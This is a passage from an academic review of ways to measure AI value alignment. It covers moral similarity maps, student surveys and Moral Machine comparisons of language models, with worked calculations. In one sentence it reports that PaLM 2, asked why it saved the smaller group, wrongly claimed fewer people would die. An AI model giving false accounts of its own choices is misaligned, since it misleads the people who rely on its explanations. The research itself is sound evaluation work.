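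If people place a case at (0, 0.5) and the system places it at (−3, 0.5), the displacement is 3, but the case stays under the cost-benefit principle. A much smaller error can change which principle applies. If people place a case at (1.9, 0) and the system places it at (2.1, 0), the displacement is only 0.2, but the case crosses the border.

The example assumes that people and the system share one set of coordinates, but multidimensional scaling doesn't guarantee this. It fits only the distances between cases, so rotating, reflecting or shifting a map doesn't change the fit. If a system agreed with people about every similarity but the software produced a mirror image of their map, a case at (1.5, 0) would appear at (−1.5, 0). The distance of 3 between the two points would wrongly suggest a disagreement.

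Researchers therefore need to align the maps before comparing them. Verheyen and Peterson aligned maps from different groups of students using Procrustes analysis, which turns and resizes one map to fit another as closely as possible. But the fit depends on all the cases together, so if a system badly misplaces one case, the alignment can shift the others. Some of the error then appears as small displacements of cases that the system judged exactly as people do. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing the distances within each map, or by checking only which prototype is nearest to each case.

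People also weight the dimensions differently, which can change the principle a case falls under. A case at (1.2, 1.2) on the example map is 1.70 from cost-benefit and 1.97 from autonomy, so it falls under cost-benefit. For someone who cares twice as much about the horizontal dimension, the distances are 2.68 and 2.41, so the case falls under autonomy. A system that disagrees with the average map might therefore agree with many of the people whose judgements were averaged to make it.

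Researchers could also use the map to test a system without any human data. Verheyen and Peterson suggest checking whether people apply the same principle to cases they consider morally similar, as Aristotle's advice requires, and researchers could check a machine in the same way. A good result would show that the system is consistent but would not establish value alignment, since a system can consistently apply principles that people reject.

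### What counts as a violation

Moral violations are choices, so placing a case differently on a map is not in itself a violation. Neither is applying a different principle, because a principle only sets the test an act must pass, and someone still has to work out which acts pass it.

Suppose the first case in the example is whether to close a bridge after an engineer reports a possible crack. If closing it would cost little, cost-benefit analysis and precaution both favour closing it. The system then does what people think is right, but for a different reason from theirs. If closing it would be very costly and the crack is probably harmless, cost-benefit analysis may favour keeping it open while precaution favours closing it. The system then commits a violation by closing a bridge that people think should stay open.

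The second case can also go wrong, even though people and the system both use the cost-benefit principle, because the system may overestimate an option's benefits and choose it when people judge it worse. A change of principle is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. A measure based on regions compares something closer to moral reasons than to verdicts, which can help researchers predict how a system will handle unfamiliar cases. To count violations, they would also have to record what the system did in each case and how people judged it.

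### Whether distance can stand for severity

People who rate similarity judge how alike cases are, and they are not asked how bad it would be to get one of them wrong. A larger displacement therefore may not be a worse error, although treating it as one would give every mistake a number without anyone having to rate how bad it is.

One difficulty is that distance is the same in both directions, whereas the severity of a mistake often isn't. Before the Challenger launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that cold weather could cause a seal to leak, but he had little data to prove it. His superiors went ahead and seven astronauts died. Suppose one system treats a launch like this as a cost-benefit question when people would treat it as a matter of precaution, and another makes the opposite mistake with a routine launch. The first may contribute to a disaster, while the second may cause an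 unnecessary delay. Yet the displacement is the same for both if the system's position in each case is people's position in the other.

Cases at the same position can also differ in their stakes. Whether to replace a town's street lights and whether to replace a country's ambulances might be equally typical cost-benefit cases, so people might place them close together, even though a bad decision about the ambulances would be far worse. If people did count the stakes as part of moral similarity, the two cases would lie further apart, but one would still have to work out which direction on the map led towards greater harm, because multidimensional scaling does not label its axes.

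The same goes for the earlier comparison of A's ten minor violations with B's single grave one, of severity g. B's failure to help an injured person could result from a tiny misplacement across a border, while A's curt replies could involve large misplacements, so g cannot be determined from distances on the map. Researchers could multiply each displacement by the stakes of the case, but the stakes would be severity numbers that come from outside the space.

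Distance may be better suited to showing how clear an error is. People place the first case in the example only 0.5 from the border with precaution, so many reasonable people might also give the system's answer. The mistake would have been much more obvious if the system had assigned precaution to a case right beside the cost-benefit prototype. However, a clear error is not necessarily a severe one. Little is at stake in returning a borrowed book, although the case is clear, and a decision about a pandemic can be borderline even when thousands of lives depend on it. Researchers could test whether distances still track severity in some field by asking people to rate the severity of the same errors separately.

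### Overlapping regions

If each principle has only one prototype, the borders between regions are sharp, and any case not on a border falls under exactly one principle. Few people who use mid-level principles think ethics works like this. A decision about a vaccine, for example, can raise questions of precaution, fairness and autonomy at once.

Verheyen and Peterson handle such cases by using several prototypes for each principle. They suggest drawing one tessellation for every way of picking a single prototype per principle, then counting how often a case falls under each principle. With two prototypes for each of the five principles, there are 2⁵ = 32 tessellations. A case that falls under fairness in 24 of them and autonomy in eight would be 75% a matter of fairness and 25% a matter of autonomy. They call this a rough measure of the extent to which a principle applies.

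In the three-principle example, suppose precaution has a second prototype at (2.4, 0). Precaution's border with cost-benefit is then at 2 with the original prototype and at 1.2 with the new one. People's position for the first case, at 1.5, lies between these borders.

| Principle for the first case | People | System |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | 50% | 0% |
| Precaution | 50% | 100% |

The complete mismatch of principles is now partial, although no one's judgements have changed. The second case still falls fully under cost-benefit for both. Overlap makes the comparison less sensitive to small errors near a border, but the size of the disagreement now depends on which prototypes the researchers include.

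The measured agreement also depends on how researchers combine the prototypes. Peterson's basic rule compares a case with all the prototypes at once and applies the principle whose prototype is nearest. The first case is 0.9 from the new precautionary prototype and 1.5 from the cost-benefit one, so this rule places people's position fully under the precautionary principle, and people and the system would agree completely. The rule that counts tessellations can give only partial agreement for the same positions.

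Two principles can apply to the same case without difficulty if they support the same act. If they conflict, Peterson concludes that the act is right to some degree and wrong to some degree. He describes this as a moral grey zone, and applies the same analysis to cases exactly on a border. Closing the bridge could then be partly right because it is a reasonable precaution and partly wrong because it costs more than it saves. A moral violation could also be a matter of degree, but that degree would differ from severity, since an act can be only partly wrong when lives are at stake and wholly wrong in a trivial matter.

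A system that has to act must also determine which principle should prevail, which the percentages don't show. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several duties, each valid unless another overrides it, and that they must weigh these duties to find out what they ought to do. Verheyen and Peterson accept that their model doesn't capture this weighing, because people's similarity ratings describe the situation after the weighing has taken place. They illustrate the overlap between principles with the Challenger launch, a case they expect would have moved into a grey area between precaution and cost-benefit if the description had included figures for the cost of postponement. The engineer's managers would still have had to decide whether to launch.

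## Testing the moral similarity space on people and models

A map of moral similarity can serve as a standard for an AI system only if the people who rated the cases were judging the same thing. Shrader-Frechette (2017) doubts that they were in her review of Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, she argues that it makes no sense to ask how similar two cases are without saying in what respect. If one person is thinking about consequences and another about fairness, both may answer "3" without agreeing on how the cases are similar.

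Peterson argues in his defence that people may be unable to compare cases accurately along dimensions that someone else has defined. Shrader-Frechette answers that if people can't judge how similar cases are in a specified respect, there is little reason to trust their judgement when no respect is specified. But people can often see that two faces look alike without being able to explain why, and psychologists use multidimensional scaling to work out afterwards what such judgements depend on. Whether moral similarity works the same way is an empirical question.

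Another review of the book, *Martin Peterson* (Lokhorst, 2018), repeats the objection and lists more than a hundred virtues, such as acceptance and zeal, that people might have in mind when they compare cases. Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles, and why these five. Four or six prototypes would divide the space just as neatly, so the geometry alone can't show that these five principles are the right ones.

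### A survey of engineering students

Verheyen and Peterson tried to answer the objection with data. They surveyed 475 students in a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University, using ten cases, two for each of Peterson's five principles. The two cases for each principle had little in common on the surface. For autonomy, one was about internet censorship in China and the other was about a Texas law that stopped the city of Denton from banning fracking.

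Each student chose which principle should apply to each case, with "none" as an option. They also rated how similar the two cases in each of the 45 possible pairs were "from a moral point of view", on a scale from 1 to 7. They had instructions to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities, but none on what to look for instead. Students in Survey A chose principles first, while those in Survey B rated similarity first, before seeing the principles.

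Rating 45 pairs is tedious, so the researchers included questions to check that students were paying attention. They excluded anyone who failed one of these, did not understand the instructions or admitted to making too little effort. This left 392 students, 173 in Survey A and 219 in Survey B.

### Reliable averages, different individuals

The average ratings were very stable. Verheyen and Peterson split the students into halves, correlated the average ratings of the two halves, and corrected for each half having fewer raters than the whole. The resulting reliability was 0.99 in both surveys, so another group of similar students would probably produce almost the same averages. Individual students agreed much less, with an average correlation between their ratings of 0.29 in Survey A and 0.23 in Survey B.

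These figures are compatible because averaging cancels out individual differences. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters whose ratings correlate at r:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.29, the reliability is 0.45 for two raters, 0.87 for 17 and 0.99 for 173. A large enough group will therefore have highly reliable averages even if its members agree only slightly.

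For this reason, the figure of 0.99 does not refute the objection. Suppose half the students rated two cases 6 for similarity because they considered only how catastrophic the consequences were, while the other half rated them 2 because they considered only fairness. Large random samples of these students would consistently give an average close to 4, although no student thought the similarity was 4.

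The low correlations also mean that a system could match the average ratings exactly without closely matching individual students. If students differ from the average in unrelated ways, such a system would correlate with a typical student in Survey A at only about √0.29, or 0.54.

### Whether the ratings fit on a map

Even stable average ratings might not fit on a map. Adding dimensions lowers a map's stress, which is its misfit with the ratings, even if the ratings are meaningless, so low stress alone doesn't show that they fit. Verheyen and Peterson therefore mapped 10,000 tables of random numbers for comparison and required the stress of the real maps to be at least three standard deviations below the average for the random tables.

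| Map | Survey A | Survey B | Random average | Highest acceptable stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.174 |
| Three dimensions | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.140 | 0.092 |

All four maps passed, some of them narrowly. The researchers also ran a permutation test, which keeps the 45 average ratings but shuffles them among the pairs of cases. For example, the rating for Challenger and fracking might go to biofuels and rural broadband. The software draws a new map from the shuffled ratings, records its stress, and repeats this many times. If shuffled ratings often fitted as well as the real ones, the map would contain no information about the cases. Fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 fitted as well (p = 0.0003 to 0.0009).

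On the three-dimensional maps, the two cases for each principle lay close together, so the researchers could assign each principle its own region. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped. Verheyen and Peterson accept that one could take this as a reason to use four principles instead of five. The maps from the two surveys were similar, which suggests that students were not merely applying a list of principles they had just read.

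The next table shows how many students chose the principle that the researchers had in mind for each case.

| Case | Intended principle | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities for car safety | Cost-benefit | 58% | 68% |
| Cost of CO₂ emissions | Cost-benefit | 46% | 55% |
| Challenger launch | Precautionary | 86% | 82% |
| Banning a suspected carcinogen | Precautionary | 86% | 79% |
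| Florida water storage | Sustainability | 75% | 76% |
| Biofuels | Sustainability | 73% | 76% |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 83% | 81% |
| Fracking in Denton | Autonomy | 69% | 78% |
| Rural broadband | Fairness | 65% | 66% |
| Rocket launch pad | Fairness | 62% | 59% |

The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case, but only about 9% of students made the intended choice in all ten. That result is better than it sounds, because the percentages imply that the average student made about seven intended choices, and only about 3% of students would have made all ten if the choices had been independent. Agreement between students on the principles was roughly halfway between chance and perfect (a kappa of 0.44 in Survey A and 0.47 in Survey B).

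### How far the survey answers the objection

Individual differences scaling stretches or compresses the shared map to fit each person's ratings, so it tests the objection more directly than reliability does. A student who ignored one of the map's dimensions would have a weight near zero for it, but the lowest weight in either survey was 0.76. If catastrophe and fairness correspond to dimensions of the map, this is evidence against the extreme possibility that some students considered only catastrophe and others only fairness.

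Students who more often chose unintended principles also tended to fit the shared map less well, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. Verheyen and Peterson don't report how well the adjusted maps fitted a typical student, so it is hard to judge how much of the disagreement came from different priorities and how much from careless or inconsistent answers. Asking the same students to rate some pairs twice would have helped separate these causes.

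The survey refutes the strong claim that moral similarity ratings are random or entirely personal, but it doesn't establish that the students shared one concept of moral similarity. A measure can describe the group as a whole without a shared concept, much as an election needs only a vote total and not a shared reason for voting. A stable group average is enough for that purpose, but not for predicting what a particular member would accept.

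The structure also depended heavily on having two cases per principle. There are 32 ways to choose one case for each principle, and the large majority of the resulting maps failed the permutation test. Ratings from a separate sample of 204 students, who saw only five cases, led to a similar conclusion. Verheyen and Peterson infer that the structure is mostly local, meaning it comes mainly from the close resemblance between the two cases for each principle.

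The test may explain part of the failure. Five cases give only ten ratings, and the relative positions of five points in three dimensions can vary in nine independent ways, so almost any set of ratings, shuffled or not, will fit fairly well. But the larger distances on the full maps also fitted the ratings less well than the smaller ones. This is a problem for the geometric method because the borders between principles depend on the distances between the prototypes of different principles.

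The researchers also drew maps without the similarity ratings, counting two cases as alike whenever a student chose the same principle for both. These maps closely resembled the originals, which supports Peterson's claim that people tend to apply the same principle to cases they find morally similar. The result also raises the question of whether the ratings are needed in practice, since ten multiple-choice questions produced nearly the same map as 45 comparisons.

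Small groups often gave unstable results. With random samples of 20 students, 41% of the two-dimensional maps from Survey A and 30% of those from Survey B failed at least one of the two tests. In three dimensions, the failure rates were 50% and 37%. Most maps from samples of 80 passed, although 14% of the three-dimensional maps from Survey A still failed. But groups of about 20 still had average reliabilities of 0.86 to 0.88, so a researcher who checked only reliability could trust a map little better than noise.

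The survey does less to answer another of Shrader-Frechette's criticisms, that short case descriptions steer people towards a principle. The description of Germany's nuclear phase-out in Peterson's book mentioned the Fukushima meltdowns but not the subsidies for nuclear power or who pays after an accident. Most respondents chose the precautionary principle, and she suspects that some of them would have chosen cost-benefit or fairness if they had been given more facts.

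The later survey has the same weakness. Its autonomy principle is about people's "independence, self-governance or freedom", and the question in the fracking case is whether it was right to restrict the "independence, self-governance and freedom" of property owners, so students could match the two by their wording. The researchers could test for this by rewriting each case with facts relevant to several principles and checking whether its position on the map changed.

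The survey also does not explain why there should be five principles. Students chose "none" only 3% to 4% of the time, but the researchers had selected every case to illustrate one of the five. Lokhorst suggests using factor analysis, which finds the common influences behind many answers, to look for principles without starting from a list.

### Learning moral ratings from similarity

Verheyen and Peterson did not test any AI system. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether systems whose similarity judgements match people's learn people's moral ratings more easily. The models in the revised version date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

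Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that a machine can misread people's values if it does not share their concepts. For example, someone who doesn't realise they are standing in a bike lane may appear to want to be hit by a bicycle. Rane and colleagues supported the argument with simulated mazes and a study of 100 people, but did not collect moral ratings.

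Wynn and colleagues used 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from the justice questions in the ETHICS benchmark. The actions ranged from stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper to wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100. Another 200 rated how similar pairs of actions were in general, not how similar they were morally, and each of the 1,225 pairs received more than 20 ratings.

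The researchers then obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 models. Four were GPT models, which they prompted for ratings. The other 16 were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists can represent the difference in meaning between two texts. GPT-4's scores had the highest correlation with people's, a modest 0.396, and the lowest correlation for any model was 0.063.

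In the main experiment, the language models did not learn anything themselves. Wynn and colleagues gave each model's similarity scores to a simple learning program, which used them to predict the rating of an action from the ratings of similar ones. Suppose the program has learned that stealing a quarter scores 10 and paying for coffee scores 80, and must now predict the score for refusing to pay a taxi. If it gives the theft a weight of 0.8 and the coffee 0.2, a simple weighted average is 24. If the similarity scores mainly reflect shared words such as "pay", the weights might be reversed, giving 66. (These numbers are invented, and the actual program used a more elaborate formula.)

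At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten available actions and received that action's average human rating, with a little random noise. It could learn from only 25 of the 50 actions. In a second phase, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback, so it had to rely on their similarity to the first 25.

Programs with more human-like similarity scores did better on the new actions. Human-likeness correlated at 0.63 with the average moral rating of the chosen actions and at −0.69 with the number of immoral choices (those rated below 50). The similarities between familiar and new actions mattered most. When the researchers measured human-likeness on these pairs alone, the correlations strengthened to 0.77 and −0.77.

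During the learning phase, human-likeness was associated with a higher average rating (0.36) but also with slightly more immoral choices (0.14). Wynn and colleagues found that the more human-like programs chose more actions just below the cutoff of 50 but far fewer of the worst ones. Counting violations therefore made these programs look worse, but averaging the ratings made them look better because the average reflects severity, as can happen with systems A and B.

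The researchers report p-values below 0.0001 for most of these correlations, but a correlation of 0.36 among 20 models could not produce a p-value that low. They must have counted repeated runs of the same model as separate data points, which makes it harder to tell whether the result would hold for other models.

Some unrelated factor might make better models both more human-like and more useful for learning. To address this, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved the embedding models' similarity scores towards the human ones, leaving everything else unchanged. Performance improved for all the models. This is stronger evidence than the correlations provide that the similarity scores themselves affected performance.

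In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the human similarity scores with scores based on the length of each description. The program made an average of 18 immoral choices in 1,000 steps among new actions when it used human similarity, and 438 when it used length. Similar correlations appeared for eight other qualities, including honesty, loyalty and popularity. The exception was difficulty, whose correlation with performance on new actions was −0.24. The researchers suggest that people differ too much in what they find difficult for a shared set of similarities to help.

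In a smaller experiment, Wynn and colleagues tested more directly whether similarity can measure value alignment. They had nine chat models choose the actions themselves and rate how moral the actions were. Models with more human-like similarity scores had slightly smaller errors in their moral ratings, but the correlation was only −0.15, so similarity scores would have been a poor substitute for asking these models for their moral ratings. Most of the models made fewer than one immoral choice on average, which left little room for their choices to differ.

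### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies compare people with newer models in other ways, but none of the studies below asked both people and models to rate the moral similarity of the same pairs of cases. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) comes closest to Peterson's method. It compares how ten basic values relate to one another in people and in models. Each person or model run receives a score for every value. The researchers calculate which values tend to go together and represent these relationships as positions in a space. In people, the values typically form a circle. The similarity score is one minus the misfit that remains after the researchers align the human and model layouts.

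A high score would show that the values are related in similar ways, but not that people and models give them the same priority. Suppose two groups' ratings are identical except that everyone in one group rates security 20 points lower. The correlations between values would be the same in both groups, so their layouts would match perfectly.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* shows that GPT-4's ratings of colours and consonants produce similarity maps with patterns like those found in people. But agreement on ratings does not guarantee agreement on similarity. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people's ratings of sentences better than the pattern of similarities between the sentences. In one study, correlations between model and human similarity patterns ranged from about 0.50 to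 0.85 for a GPT model and from about 0.10 to 0.35 for a Llama model.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and five models judged whistleblowers and rated their motives. The models reproduced some of the broad patterns in people's judgements, but described the disclosures as more helpful and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less closely linked to judgements of moral character than they were in people. A map of the moral similarity space might reveal such differences, which a match rate would miss.

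Other researchers have looked for moral structure inside the models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short moral scenarios to find a direction in each model's internal activity for each concern. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled and checked whether posts about care, for example, lay further along the care direction than other posts.

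Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' distinctions between the five concerns agree with human judgements. They also changed the models' moral answers by pushing the models' internal activity along these directions, which suggests that the directions affect behaviour. But the human labels record which moral concern a post expresses, so the comparison can't show whether a model that recognises a post is about loyalty also agrees with people about who was right.

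*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports more mixed results from three smaller models, with liberty as a sixth concern. The directions for the six concerns were distinct but overlapped. Their average similarity was 0.26, on a measure where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another, but this grouping did not appear. Its absence is weak evidence, because six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 0.10.

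Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. If this dilemma were just a mixture of care and authority, its direction would lie in the plane formed by the directions for those two concerns. The dilemmas fit the planes for their own concerns better than the planes for mismatched pairs, but most of their variation lay outside the plane. If the same is true of people, a conflict between two principles may not be simply a point where their regions overlap. The study had no human similarity ratings to test this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the study's sentences and dilemmas from handwritten examples.

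Peterson's method also assumes that each principle with a single prototype has a convex region. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested for convexity in neural networks by taking two items from the same class and checking whether the points between them also belonged to that class. They found approximately convex regions in models of images, sound, text and other data, but did not test moral concepts.

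*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tests a newer form of the question behind Wynn and colleagues' experiment, whether similarity predicts what a system will learn. It describes training models to follow one of 66 values and measuring how their behaviour changed on the others. Similarities calculated from the model's internal activity while it applied the values predicted these changes much better than similarities between written descriptions of the values. The internal similarities may help developers predict the side effects of training, but because they come from the model rather than from people, they do not show whether people would approve of those effects.

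A direct comparison of moral maps would also have to avoid cases the model may have been trained on. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' moral ratings were nearly identical to people's for a set of existing scenarios, but matched them considerably less closely after researchers changed the wording. Verheyen and Peterson published their cases along with the intended principles, so a current model's training data may include both. A fair test would need new or reworded cases, with new human ratings of the same text.

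## Comparing language models with the public on the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, has produced a large public record of human choices in one kind of dilemma. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

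The dilemmas vary nine features. Six concern the characters at risk: their species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness, and social status. The other three are whether the car has to swerve, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Researchers can give a language model text dilemmas built in the same way and compare its nine preferences with people's.

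### From choices to a distance

The average marginal component effect measures the strength of each preference. It is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one of its features changes. On the Moral Machine, this is the share of cases in which people spare characters with a feature, minus the share in which they spare characters with the opposite feature.

| Who is crossing legally | Choices | Child spared | Elderly person spared |
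|---|---|---|---|
| The child | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| The elderly person | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 25 |

The effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. An effect of 1 means that people always spare the young, −1 that they always spare the old, and 0 that they favour neither on average. People spare whoever is crossing legally in 45 + 20 = 65 cases, so the effect of crossing legally is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Each character crosses legally equally often, so this preference does not distort the age effect.

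The effect of age in the worldwide data is 0.49, so people spare the younger side in about 75% of dilemmas that set young against old. The only comparably strong preferences are for sparing humans over pets and for sparing more lives.

The usual way to compare a model with people is to take the straight-line distance between their two lists of effects:

D = √Σₖ (mₖ − hₖ)²,

where mₖ is the model's effect for feature k and hₖ is people's. If a model's effects in the example were 0.20 for age and 0.70 for law, it would differ from people by 0.30 and 0.40, and the distance would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.50.

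### The study of 52 models

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) first applied this measure to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The prompt described the two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked which was better for autonomous driving. In one scenario, the car either hits three elderly people crossing on a red light or swerves into a barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside.

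Takemoto discarded any answer that did not clearly pick one case. This removed about 5% of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 20% from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter version gave almost no valid answers, so Takemoto left it out. Discarding answers can bias the estimated effects if a model gives unclear answers to some kinds of dilemma more often than others.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the comparison to 52 models, using the same prompts. The models included successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, along with open models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. The newest dated from late 2024. Each model answered 50,000 scenarios, or 10,000 if it was slow or expensive to run, except OpenAI's o1, which answered 5,000.

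A model that picked at random is a useful baseline for interpreting the distances. Its nine effects would all be about zero, so its distance would depend only on the human effects. Based on the rounded human figures that Ahmad and Takemoto give, that distance would be 1.1 to 1.2.

| Models | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.7–0.8 |
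| GPT-3.5 | 0.7–0.9 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9–1.0 |
| Random choice | 1.1–1.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 2.0 |

Even the best version of GPT-4 was therefore about half as far from people's choices as random choices would be. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, so a typical open model did no better than chance. A model can do worse than chance if it tends to choose the opposite of what people choose. The smaller Gemma 2 models, for example, tended to save the smaller group.

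Open models with more than 10 billion parameters had a median distance of 0.9, the same as the proprietary models. Larger open models tended to be closer to people (the rank correlation between size and distance was −0.54), but there were clear exceptions. For example, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 was closer (1.2) than the 3-billion-parameter version (1.5).

Newer versions were not reliably closer to the public's choices. The small Llama models went from 1.1 to 0.8 and then to 1.6 over three generations, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma went from 1.1 to 1.2 to 2.0. Claude Sonnet improved from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, but rose to 1.0 after a later update. GPT-4 reached its best score of 0.6 in January 2024 and was at 0.8 by April.

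A large change in behaviour can also have little effect on the distance. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an effect of −0.7, while a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly, at 0.7. The human effect is 0.1, so the reversal only reduced the gap on this feature from 0.8 to 0.6.

### Which preferences differed

Like people, most models chose to have the car spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Their choices matched people's less closely on the other features, four of which are in the next table. A positive number means a preference for the first group named.

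| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | Above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

When a model's preference ran in the same direction as people's, it was often stronger. GPT-4's effect for sparing more lives was above 0.9, against about 0.6 for people, which means that GPT-4 saved the larger group in more than 95% of cases and people did so in roughly 80%. Age was an exception, as the GPT-4o models favoured the young by only 0.2, against 0.5 for people, and later versions of GPT-3.5 were nearly neutral.

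A study of other dilemmas gives some support for the result on numbers of lives. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini on 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas. They found the models generally more utilitarian than people, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that the models learned principles such as "women and children first" from their training data and apply them too rigidly. That could explain the preference for women, but it fits badly with the weak preference for the young. A model's stated reasons may not help much in explaining its choices. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had saved the smaller of two groups, it often answered, wrongly, that fewer people would die.

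### Results from 2026

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, including DeepSeek V3.2 and models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. Of these, 95% came out in 2024 or 2025. For the proprietary models, Takemoto had to use published estimates of size.

Distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. The fitted line puts a model with 1 billion parameters at about 1.4 and one with 1,000 billion at 0.7, so halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models, and adding the release date did not improve the prediction. This agrees with the earlier finding about updates, although two years of releases may be too short to show gradual progress.

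Models that reason at length before answering were closer to human judgements, especially if the models were small. Takemoto estimates that reasoning reduces the distance from those judgements by about 30% for models with 1 billion parameters, but only about 9% for models with 100 billion.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models, including Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, with people in 20 countries. It used MultiTP, a multilingual version of the test that covers six of the nine features. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was the furthest from people, although Ahmad and Takemoto had found it to be one of the closest of their 52 models. The two studies differed in language, features, human data and probably the numerical precision of the model, so it is hard to say which difference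 changed the result. But a model's rank doesn't reliably carry over from one version of the test to another.

None of these studies covers the leading proprietary models of late 2026. Takemoto's trend suggests that larger ones would match people's choices more closely, but GPT-4o matched them less closely than GPT-4 did, so the trend doesn't reliably predict how any particular model will compare.

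### Sensitivity to the wording

The distance between a model's preferences and the public's means little if a trivial change to the prompt alters the model's preferences. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's original test on Llama 2 and obtained virtually identical results. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", which changed the model's decisions and often reversed its preferences. Swapping the two labels also made a notable difference.

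Oh and Demberg also found that features were unevenly distributed between the two cases in the scenarios. Suppose choosing Case 1 spares the younger group in 60% of the scenarios about age. A model that ignored the content and always answered "Case 1" would then appear to favour the young by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. When they balanced the scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several features. They conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

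Takemoto (2026) cites this criticism and accepts that other prompts might change the numbers, but expects the overall trends to hold. This is plausible for the effect of size, since 75 models are unlikely to share exactly the same quirks. But that effect could also arise because larger models are better at reading the question, rather than because their moral judgements are closer to people's. The criticism is a bigger problem for comparisons between individual models, where a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily come from the labels.

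Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), who introduced MultiTP in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, checked more carefully for the effects of option order and wording. They presented every dilemma in both orders so that a preference for the first option would not be mistaken for a moral preference. They also tested five wordings of the prompts on two Llama 3 models, in 14 languages. At least four of the five wordings produced the same answer for 75.9% of the dilemmas. This is reasonably stable, but in almost a quarter of the dilemmas, at least two wordings produced a different answer from the rest.

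### Equal weights for unequal preferences

The distance weights all nine features equally. Suppose two models each match people exactly on every feature but one. The first has an effect of 0.1 for sparing more lives, where people have 0.7. The second has an effect of 0.7 for sparing pedestrians over passengers, where people have 0.1. Both models are 0.6 from people, although the first saves the larger group only 55% of the time and the second merely exaggerates a weak human preference.

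GPT-4's preferences differ from people's by about 0.4 on pedestrians versus passengers, and by about 0.3 on each of species, number of lives, gender, law and fitness. These six gaps alone give a distance of √(0.16 + 5 × 0.09) = 0.78, close to the reported figures. The gap on pedestrians versus passengers adds more to the distance than the gap on number of lives, even though people barely prefer to spare pedestrians.

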